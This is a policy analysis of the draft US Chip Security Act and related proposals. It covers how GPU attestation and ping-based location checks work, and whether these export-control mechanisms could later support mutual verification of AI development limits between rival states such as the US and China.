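# How the first national AI chip mandates can rule out or leave room for verification between rival states

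## What a chip mandate does and what mutual verification would need from it

AI chips are processors built for the large volume of arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), and a company that trains a leading AI model runs thousands of such chips together for months. Very few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Governments with power over those firms can partly control who gets to build frontier AI.

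The United States has used that hold mainly against China, through export controls meant to keep adversaries from developing and deploying advanced AI. From 2022 an exporter needed a licence to send China any chip above set performance thresholds, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, refused applications by default. In January 2026 BIS moved chips below a new set of thresholds to case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

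Some chips reach China anyway. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this diversion indisputable, though nobody knows its exact volume. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates it at tens of thousands of chips a year. Many chips pass through server builders, distributors and a diffuse network of resellers, and buyers can hide behind shell companies. Inspectors do not always catch the diversion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges that they set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm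 during the inspection.

A chip mandate is a national rule that requires a security or checking mechanism for AI chips, usually as a condition of export. It targets diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Its appeal is that a secret number inside a working chip is much harder to copy than a sticker. The leading American proposal, the Chip Security Act, is still a bill before Congress.

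The same mechanisms might one day support mutual verification, in which rival states that have agreed to limit some kinds of AI development test each other's compliance without trusting the other's word or equipment. No international agreement uses checks on AI chips today. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and many of the technologies they would need do not exist yet. Avellar and Grunewald nonetheless see export enforcement as a chance to try out methods that wider agreements could use later. Whether that works depends on design details that a drafter concerned only with smuggling would have little reason to consider.

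### One check, step by step

A check involves several layers of software and hardware. The driver is software on the host computer that lets other programs use the chip. Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip, and the manufacturer can usually update it. The root of trust, beneath both, is the part of the chip, fixed at manufacture, on which all later security checks depend. In Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the root of trust starts from keys that Nvidia fuses into the GPU, and the chip verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts up.

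Those signatures depend on a signing key, a secret number. Whoever holds the key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public number can confirm where the message came from without learning the secret. The manufacturer signs firmware updates with one key. Each chip carries another, which it uses to sign statements, called attestations, about its own identity, software or activity. The verifier is the party or server that checks an attestation and decides whether it passes.

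Nvidia already ships this function, chiefly for the security of cloud customers who share hardware with strangers. A developer's post on the company's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and an account by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues of Intel and Nvidia together give the sequence:

1. The verifier's side generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it with a request to the computer that hosts the chip. A recording of an earlier reply will not contain the right nonce.
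2. The driver passes the request to a small processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements. These are in effect fingerprints of the driver and of the firmware that starts the GPU.
3. The verifier obtains the chip's certificate, which ties the chip's key to Nvidia, and asks an Nvidia service whether the certificate is still valid.
4. The verifier tests the signature on the report against that certificate.
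5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for authentic components, which Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements.
6. The verifier issues a result. Nvidia's remote service delivers it as a signed token on which other programs can rely.

These steps do not establish where the chip is. In ping-based location verification, a landmark server, which is a server at a known place, sends the challenge and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from a chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. The signature ties the reply to one particular chip, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard the chip's private key as the main security issue. Anyone who extracts it can have a different machine, in a convenient place, answer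 for the chip.

Nvidia is involved in nearly every step. It fuses the keys into the chip, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. It also offers to run the verifier. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its remote attestation service advertises that customers need no checking infrastructure of their own. Customers can also use a verifier on their own premises, but it still compares the chip with Nvidia's reference values.

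### Believing an answer about a rival's chips

This arrangement can be good enough for national enforcement, because one state checks chips that its own companies sold and only that state has to believe the result. Nvidia is an American company, so BIS can order it to keep records or change a procedure. The check also doesn't have to be perfect, since an error means that BIS wastes an inspection or misses a shipment. Avellar and Grunewald consider a mechanism useful if it makes evasion more expensive. The CSET researchers value location checks for the leads they would generate, but warn that the checks' shortcomings have had too little attention.

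Suppose instead that the United States and China had agreed on a ceiling for AI training runs. Chinese officials would need evidence about American data centres full of chips designed by Nvidia, an American company that also created the chips' keys and can replace their firmware. A valid signature from such a chip would show that Nvidia vouches for it, but Chinese officials could not rule out that Nvidia, on orders from Washington, had issued firmware that reports falsely. American officials would have the same problem with chips designed in China.

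In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose an open design called flexHEG, which would be used first for export controls and later internationally. They concede that a rival could not entirely trust chips whose production no outsider had scrutinized. They hope that years of testing in ordinary export enforcement would make such a system acceptable as a stopgap while the two sides built something better. That seems plausible for a mechanism that the rival's engineers can examine, and much less so for a sealed one.

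Mutual verification also has to withstand a state, which is a stronger opponent than a smuggler trying to defeat the checks on the chips he ships. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and probe its circuits, though Ansari thinks it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing is a larger danger because it spreads through a whole production run.

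Even if verification produced believable evidence, states might reject it for fear of leaking secrets or giving others control over their chips. AI companies hold model weights, algorithms and user data that their governments want to protect, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that past arms-control verification had to avoid leaks of this kind to be politically acceptable. A mechanism that can disable chips remotely gives its operator leverage over another country's economy. Many states would refuse that, and Ansari points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent, cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

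### Six questions to put to a design

These differences can be turned into questions for any mechanism that a mandate might require.

Before either side can trust the other's chips, it has to be able to inspect their design. Petrie and colleagues propose that each side share design documents and source code with the other's experts, who would also take sample components apart to check that the hardware matches the documents. Export enforcement requires none of this, and an agency worried about smugglers may prefer to keep the details secret.

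*Can either side change the mechanism alone?* An inspection shows only what the mechanism did that day, and new firmware could alter it a month later. The flexHEG proposal allows several arrangements, including letting the chip's owner alone set the rules or requiring signatures from a group of states for every change.

*Does it reveal only what the parties agreed to reveal?* A well-designed check could confirm that a developer trained a model with less computation than the agreed limit, without revealing the exact amount or the training method. This is called privacy-preserving attestation, which proves a required fact while hiding others, such as the chip's owner or workload. Ansari believes perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. If so, negotiators have to decide how much of each they want, and a mechanism that sends everything to one server leaves them little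 room to choose.

*Can both sides check the result?* If one company's server issues and signs the verdict, the other side has to trust that server. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls for stronger evidence, which several parties can audit independently. It calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. US Vice President JD Vance illustrated this when an interviewer asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

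Mutual verification would need to cover both sides' chips, but an export condition reaches only chips that leave the country. It misses the ones that American companies install at home, which would be China's main concern, and the ones that Chinese firms design and make for themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that computing capacity has to be under control wherever there is enough of it to break an agreement. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

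Verifying a limit on training requires compute accounting, which means measuring how much computation chips have done and, where possible, what kind. Location data alone is not enough, because a chip can take part in a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, and an inspector who visits afterwards will find no physical trace of the computation. With compute accounting, the parties would then check whether the chips had enough unexplained working hours to hide a violation.

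States could still reach an agreement if a chip design failed to meet some of these requirements. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification, only one of which uses security features inside the chip. The others use network taps and sensors attached to the chips from outside, or rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. But where states do not trust the monitoring of chips, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they may demand to see every workload in full, which exposes secrets. As a last resort, they may power the chips down and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which gives up the income from running AI. An unusable chip mechanism would push negotiators towards those two options.

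### How hard a choice is to undo

Almost any choice in a mandate can be reversed eventually, so its effect on mutual verification depends on how long the reversal takes and how much it costs. A choice leaves room for verification if a later government could adapt it quickly and cheaply once talks with a rival became serious. If the change would come too late, or cost more than the parties would pay, the choice rules verification out. Most choices fall somewhere between these two cases.

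Server settings, such as who receives the results of a check, are the easiest to change, and an operator could change them in days. A firmware update takes longer because engineers have to write and test it and owners have to install it. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that developing firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million, and they include the whole method among those that governments and companies could put in place in about a year.

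Laws are slower and harder to predict. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that Congress was still negotiating it eighteen months later as part of the annual defence bill. New on-chip mechanisms take longest. Ansari relies on an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take about 4 more years before enough of the chips in use had them. Add-on hardware might shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

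A choice may also be harder to undo than it looks. Suppose a chip's root of trust accepts only one company's firmware. Rivals who wanted joint control could ask that company for an update that requires both their signatures, but the company could later sign another update that removes the requirement. Lasting joint control would therefore require new chips.

Delay makes this worse, because mandates work only while a few firms in a few countries dominate advanced chipmaking. That leverage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. Given the development times above, chips whose design began at the end of 2026 would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

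## What the US proposals require and what they leave open

The Chip Security Act is the most likely source of a first chip mandate, but on 4 December 2026 it still had no public final text. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to include it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the defence package could be released within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it.

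Until then, anyone judging the mandate has to work from the drafts, which differ a good deal. The 2025 versions are out of date on what a chip has to prove and which chips the requirement covers.

### Eighteen months of drafts

The bill that Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give exporters 180 days to fit location checks to AI chips bound for other countries, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering.

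By July, House drafters were working on a substitute. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) roughly doubles the May version's deadline, to one year, and lists audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms alongside technical ones. It also narrows the purpose of later improvements from stopping "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips to detecting diversion.

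The May wording had also required Commerce to study "workload verification methods". Nothing in the later drafts comes as close to compute accounting, because a workload check concerns what a chip is computing rather than where it is. The July drafters removed the phrase, and Representative Bill Huizenga's late August version, prepared for the previous year's defence bill, did not restore it. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) contains some bracketed drafting queries, including one about the register of chips that Commerce would keep: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

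In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a further substitute that no longer required exporters to verify a chip's location. Instead, they needed a mechanism that could verify whether the chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable", in the wording that Rehman quotes. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June and written for the new defence bill, kept this test but replaced the practicability qualifier with a different one.

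| Version | First mechanisms due | What a mechanism has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 Senate bill | 180 days after enactment | The chip's location |
| July and August 2025 House drafts | One year | The chip's location |
| March 2026 committee substitute | One year | Whether the chip went illegally to a destination of concern, as far as practicable |
| June 2026 defence-bill amendment | One year, after a report at 210 days and draft rules at 270 | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |

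The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The visible progress on the chip bills was in the Senate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a reposted news item, reported that the manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed before debate, would include the Chip Security Act and two companion bills. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Democrats then voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost rather than the chip provisions, and BillTrack50 records that the motion to take up the Senate bill was withdrawn on 23 July. That left the leaders of the two chambers to settle the bill's contents between themselves.

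Huizenga's June text is therefore not law, and the negotiators may have changed it. It is still the fullest version. Faisal outlined the December deal as location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips shipped abroad, which is consistent with the June text.

### Ruling out a place instead of proving one

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary of Commerce names. A chip therefore passes the new June test if it is not in one of these countries. Suppose a distributor in Malaysia sells licensed chips to an unapproved buyer in Indonesia. This is diversion in the ordinary sense, and the 2025 drafts would have required a licence holder who learned of it to report it. The chips would pass the June test unless the Secretary had named Indonesia.

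A coarse location check makes sense for detecting smuggling, because showing that a chip is not in China takes much less precision than showing which building it is in, and the owner has to disclose less. Mutual verification could also benefit from limited checks, since a result of only pass or fail exposes little about anyone's data centres.

But the test treats a chip's presence in China as the failure to be detected. An agreement with China would instead cover chips already known to be there, and the aim would be to find out what they are doing. It is unclear how the June test would even apply to a chip that BIS had licensed for sale to a Chinese company, since that chip would already be in a destination of concern legally.

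The test does not cover remote use either. Scott opened the 3 December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The June text directs Commerce to study mechanisms that reveal whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. A chip in Johor used to train a model for a laboratory in Hangzhou would therefore pass every check that the Chip Security Act obliges Commerce to impose. Congress's response to remote access is in the AI Overwatch Act instead.

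### What Commerce must do and what it may do

The timetable will probably shape the first mechanism more than any principle. Commerce would have to report to Congress on its plans within 210 days of enactment, publish draft rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year, which is also the deadline for the requirement itself. If the president signed at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027. If Commerce used all the time allowed, it would have 95 days between the draft and final rules to read comments and make changes. It could use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. That favors existing tools and rules out flexHEG, which is still a proposal, for the first round.

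Huizenga's June text lists four kinds of mechanism:

1. Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that a company with warning can move whatever it wants to hide. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for that reason. Audits put nothing into the chip, though a later agreement could send a rival's inspectors to the same racks.
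2. Periodic statements by a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for. The June text calls these attestations, but a firm makes them and no chip signs anything. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The option suits American cloud companies with data centres abroad. A Chinese official would have no reason to believe the result.
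3. Ping-based location verification through a "trusted landmark server", using software or firmware. Who has to trust the server, and who runs it, is left open.
4. Any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. A more open design could enter here once it existed.

Any one of the four can be enough, so Commerce could satisfy the act with audits and paperwork, without changing any chips. That would not harm mutual verification, but it would lose the years of field testing that make export enforcement attractive as a trial run for it.

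Commerce may also vary the mechanism "by geographical region and by party". For example, it could demand pings from resellers in Southeast Asia but accept certifications from an American cloud company in Ireland. It could also try a stronger mechanism in one region first, which might be a cautious way to introduce one that a rival could inspect. But if Commerce varied the mechanism carelessly, it would create several incompatible systems, none covering enough chips to support an agreement.

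Commerce may also keep a register of covered chips that records the location and current user of each. The 2025 drafts let it demand the necessary information only from holders of export licences. The June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing an exported chip. States that agreed to limit AI development would first have to declare what chips they had, and this register is the closest any of the drafts comes to such a declaration. Confidentiality law determines how much of the register Commerce could show to another government.

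The final rule may also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country, after a reasonable time for repairs. This improves on the 2025 drafts, which required a report only when a licence holder had credible information that something was wrong, because it would also cover a chip that stops responding. It is weaker than the drafts in that Commerce can leave the reporting duty out.

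The clause on "enhanced" mechanisms leaves the most room for mutual verification. The Commerce Department must assess possible improvements within two years of enactment and again in each of the following three years. It may require an improvement within two years of completing an assessment. If the act were signed at the end of 2026, the assessments would run from the end of 2028 to the end of 2031, and the last new requirement could come at the end of 2033. On Ansari's pessimistic estimate, the chipmaking leverage behind the mandate would already have eroded by then.

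Two changes since 2025 have made this clause less useful. The August 2025 draft required Commerce to impose the improvements it identified, while the June text only permits it to do so. The more serious change is in the purposes allowed. The 2025 drafts allowed improvements that served any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate, which would easily have covered preparing for an agreement with China. The June text instead lists compliance with export law, detection of diversion and smuggling intermediaries, American technology leadership, orderly implementation and responses to industry complaints. Commerce could still study methods against "unauthorized use", which is broad enough to include research into workload checks. To require such a check, it would probably first have to write limits on use into export licences, then justify the check as a way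 of enforcing them.

The waiver lets Commerce suspend any requirement if it finds that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with a large volume of foreign chips outside the mandate. Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice, up from seven in the 2025 drafts, and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but they would be easiest to meet once Chinese chips were selling widely around the world. The mandate is therefore most likely to be suspended when mutual verification would matter most.

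*Rules of construction.* A final group of clauses limits how the act may be read. Nothing in it may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch, which disables the chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops it working outside a permitted area. This is good for mutual verification, since many states would refuse such chips. However, the act does not forbid the Secretary from requiring these mechanisms, and another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. A determined administration might try to require geofencing under those powers, and it would not obviously lose in court.

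The act also does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware". The 2025 drafts referred to any "hardware-based" location mechanism, which could have covered a check that only relied on the root of trust already in the chip. The newer wording leaves such a check available. It also applies only to location, so it would not block new circuits for measuring computation or resisting tampering, if Commerce could justify them as enhancements.

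### Chips outside the mandate

The last rule in the same list matters most for mutual verification. Under it, nothing in the June text may be construed to direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. The August 2025 draft had no such clause, but its requirement also applied only to chips crossing a border or changing hands abroad. The exemption therefore did not narrow the mandate much, but it gave American data-centre owners an explicit promise of a limit that had previously followed from the use of export law.

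The act has other gaps. It covers chips and computers under certain entries on the US export control list, along with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes central processing units and chips whose main job is to route traffic across a network. Companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, do not have to build in any mechanism, although Commerce could ask them for information for its register. And because the duty arises when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, it does not cover chips already in foreign data centres until they move or change user.

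The proposals only partly cover chips designed outside the United States. The words "functionally equivalent" could in principle include a Chinese chip, but the duty still depends on an export, re-export or transfer that American law controls. A processor that a Chinese company designs, has made in China and installs in China involves none of these. The 2025 drafts expressly allowed Commerce to issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The June text drops that express power and refers generally to existing export law. Its waiver clause mentions foreign chips "not covered by the requirements of this section", so the drafters evidently expected some foreign chips to fall outside the requirements.

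A mandate against smuggling is still useful with gaps of this kind. If it covers half the chips at risk, it makes smuggling that half harder, and the benefit grows roughly in proportion to coverage. For verifying an agreement on AI development, however, coverage becomes valuable only when the unchecked chips are too few for a violation. For example, two states might agree to a ceiling on training runs, where a forbidden run would take 50,000 chips. If one state owned a million chips and the mandate covered only the 200,000 that were abroad, perfect checks on those would give the other state almost no assurance, because the remaining 800,000 could carry out sixteen forbidden runs at once.

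The American mandate fails that test for both countries, because it covers neither the chips in American data centres nor the Chinese-designed chips in China. It would mostly cover American chips in third countries, which would not be either government's main worry. It is also not reciprocal, since the US government alone would write the rules, hold the register and choose which countries count as concerning.

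Congress could later extend the mandate to chips inside the United States, but it would need a new statute. The enhancement power applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, and export law has little reach over a chip that never leaves the country. How long the extension took would depend on what Commerce had already accepted as compliance. If Nvidia had met the mandate with firmware for its whole product line, the chips in American data centres would already carry the mechanism, and Congress would only need to require its use. If Commerce had accepted audits and certifications instead, those chips would have no mechanism to activate. The politics look harder than the engineering. A bipartisan bill whose duties apply only to chips abroad has taken more than eighteen months to get this far, and American cloud companies would presumably fight a domestic version.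 An agreement that bound China equally would at least give Congress a reason to regulate domestic chips, which it lacks today.

American law cannot impose checks on the Chinese side. Beijing would have to impose its own or accept them by treaty, and the package in the defence bill makes that harder to ask for. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman who, responding to all three chip bills, told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The other two bills would also shrink the mandate's reach. A ban on selling advanced chips to China for at least 18 months would mean fewer chips there containing an American mechanism, and it would give Chinese companies more reason to buy from domestic designers.

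It is unclear whether any other state is preparing a comparable mandate, and the American bills do little to bring one about. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment, but the June text of the Chip Security Act has no request that allies adopt their own chip checks.

### How the clauses divide

Judged by the time and cost of reversing them, few clauses foreclose mutual verification outright. Most of the outcome rests with Commerce.

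| Clause in the June 2026 text | Effect | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for chips in the United States | Foreclosing | A new act of Congress |
| Partial reach over foreign-designed chips | Foreclosing | Chinese law or a treaty |
| Only techniques feasible at enactment | Foreclosing, for the first round | The enhancement power, from about 2028 |
| Enhanced mechanisms | Preserving, until about 2033 | Commerce could decline to use it |
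| No direction to require kill switches or geofencing | Preserving | Action under other export powers |
| No direction to change hardware for location checks | Preserving, for other kinds of hardware | A later Congress could widen the clause |
| Four permitted kinds of mechanism | Left to Commerce | A new rule |
| Variation by region and party | Left to Commerce | A new rule |
| Register of chips and users | Left to Commerce | An agency decision, within confidentiality law |
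| Waiver | Left to Commerce | Congress, after 30 days' notice |

The two entries on coverage that rule out verification between rival states matter more than the rest. Even if Commerce chose an open, privacy-preserving mechanism wherever it has discretion, the mandate would still cover the wrong chips for an agreement. But Commerce would have tested a design that a later law or treaty could extend.

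### The argument over feasibility

Supporters argue that chips are reaching China and that the government cannot find them once they leave the country. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the act as the part of the package that detects smuggling, while the other two bills tighten controls on sales of chips and equipment. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to Scott that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but insisted that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

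The 2025 drafters also made a commercial argument, that the government could let more chips go to friendly countries with less delay if it could check where they were. The June text keeps some of this idea, since it requires Commerce to advise Congress on whether chips with security mechanisms should face looser controls. Faster licences would give buyers a reason to accept checks. That incentive could matter beyond preventing smuggling, because mutual verification will also need chip owners to cooperate.

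The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this assurance in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

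That remark is weak evidence on its own, because it was unrecorded and was reported by a politician who wants the bill to pass. Other facts support him. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of location firmware at under $1 million, which suggests that the engineering is modest. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require many cloud customers outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking processors. The association's objection can also apply only to the act's technical options, since audits and company certifications are neither new nor infeasible.

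The two sides may be using the word differently for those options. Nvidia can very likely make a chip answer a timed challenge, but Foster's account doesn't address whether a well-funded attacker could fake the answer. It is also fair to call any such system "untested" across hundreds of thousands of chips.

The disagreement will not end when the act passes, because the June text ties the requirement to Commerce's recommendations, which must be "technically feasible" and "cost-effective". If the industry persuaded the department in 2027 that pings were not ready, it could move the department towards paperwork without any change to the statute. The industry has shown that it will spend money on such campaigns. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against an earlier chip bill of his, which Congress left out of the previous year's defence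 package.

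## Choosing how a chip's location is proved

Huizenga's June text names several mechanisms, but only ping-based location verification takes its evidence from the chip itself. The others depend on an inspector's visit or a company's records, and exporters who are free to choose will probably pick the cheapest one.

### How a ping bounds a distance

A ping check adds a clock to the ordinary attestation sequence:

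1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The verifier turns the time into a maximum distance. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km.
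5. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the fastest reply.

The round-trip time gives an upper bound on the chip's distance, not an estimate. Router queues, indirect cable routes and slow software on the host computer all lengthen the round trip, so a chip 20 km away might also take 2 milliseconds to answer. No reply can arrive sooner than light could make the journey. A smuggler can therefore make a chip look further away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting its key.

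Suppose an exporter has a licence for chips in Johor, and each chip must reply to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal in fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. Because a microwave link can be faster than fibre, a cautious verifier would assume that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 50% faster than in fibre. A reply within 2 milliseconds would then place the chip within 300 km of the landmark, which still rules out Shenzhen.

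A late reply is much harder to interpret, because a chip at its declared site on a congested line looks the same as a chip in Shenzhen. AI Frontiers notes that tampering with the delays produces a suspiciously broad range of possible locations. That gives an inspector a reason to visit, but it doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip.

Accuracy depends heavily on how close the nearest landmark is. A server 1,000 km from a chip can never place it within 500 km, however good the connection. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore put landmarks in or near the major data-centre hubs. Chips near a border need to be located more precisely. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could still be in China.

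Using several landmark servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every server's circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways of combining the measurements. One calculates how far the chip could be, in each direction, from the place its owner claims. The other searches for the most likely location. The first is safer against an owner who may be cheating, because delaying some responses can shift the estimated location but cannot shrink any server's circle.

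### How much delay to forgive

The verifier also has to decide how late a reply may be. A limit set by geography alone is sound, but it fails honest chips with poor connections. A looser limit passes them and gives a smuggler room to relay the signals by cable from somewhere else. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, express the trade-off in a formula:

*d* = *c* × (*T* − *t*) / 2

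Here *T* is the longest round trip the verifier accepts, *t* is the fastest round trip from an honest chip, *c* is the speed of light in fibre, and *d* is the longest relay a smuggler could hide. In their simulation of a check over ordinary 5G mobile service, *T* had to exceed *t* by 39.28 milliseconds to pass 99.9% of honest replies. By the formula, that gap could hide a relay almost 4,000 km long. A low-latency form of 5G reduced the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, which could hide a relay of 260 km.

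The more precise design needs new chips, because it puts a 5G radio and a cryptographic engine inside the GPU's package. It also needs a private mobile cell at every approved site. Rajaraman and colleagues have so far only simulated it, with one device per cell. The chip would stop computing whenever its short-lived permission to run expired, so the design is a kill switch as well as a location check. A less precise check over the internet that cannot turn anything off would probably be a better basis for a future agreement.

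### What CSET compared

CSET's September 2026 study is the fullest comparison of methods. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors, lists the five categories reviewed: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and topology-based methods, which infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

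The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The rest failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. GPS failed even though it locates things well outdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

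To choose between the two remaining methods, pings and inspections, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This consistency helps because estimates of smuggling are so uncertain. One estimate, cited by Tavenner, is that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, because a failed ping is only a lead that somebody has to check in person.

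The study describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where the idea of delay-based checks on AI chips took shape, was more optimistic in 2024. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it predates any draft mandate covering a large share of the world's AI chips.

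IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors went more often to larger sites. That is one inspection for roughly every 2,400 chips over the six months, so the estimate depends on most chips being in large data centres. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. Even ten times that would be a tiny fraction of the price, so cost alone is a poor reason for a drafter to leave out either method.

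Pings have limits that more money would not easily remove. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Tech Times report that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, a distance that signals in fibre cover and return in only a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is usually good enough for the June test, but not for reliably telling neighbouring data centres apart. According to the same account, well-resourced adversaries could also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

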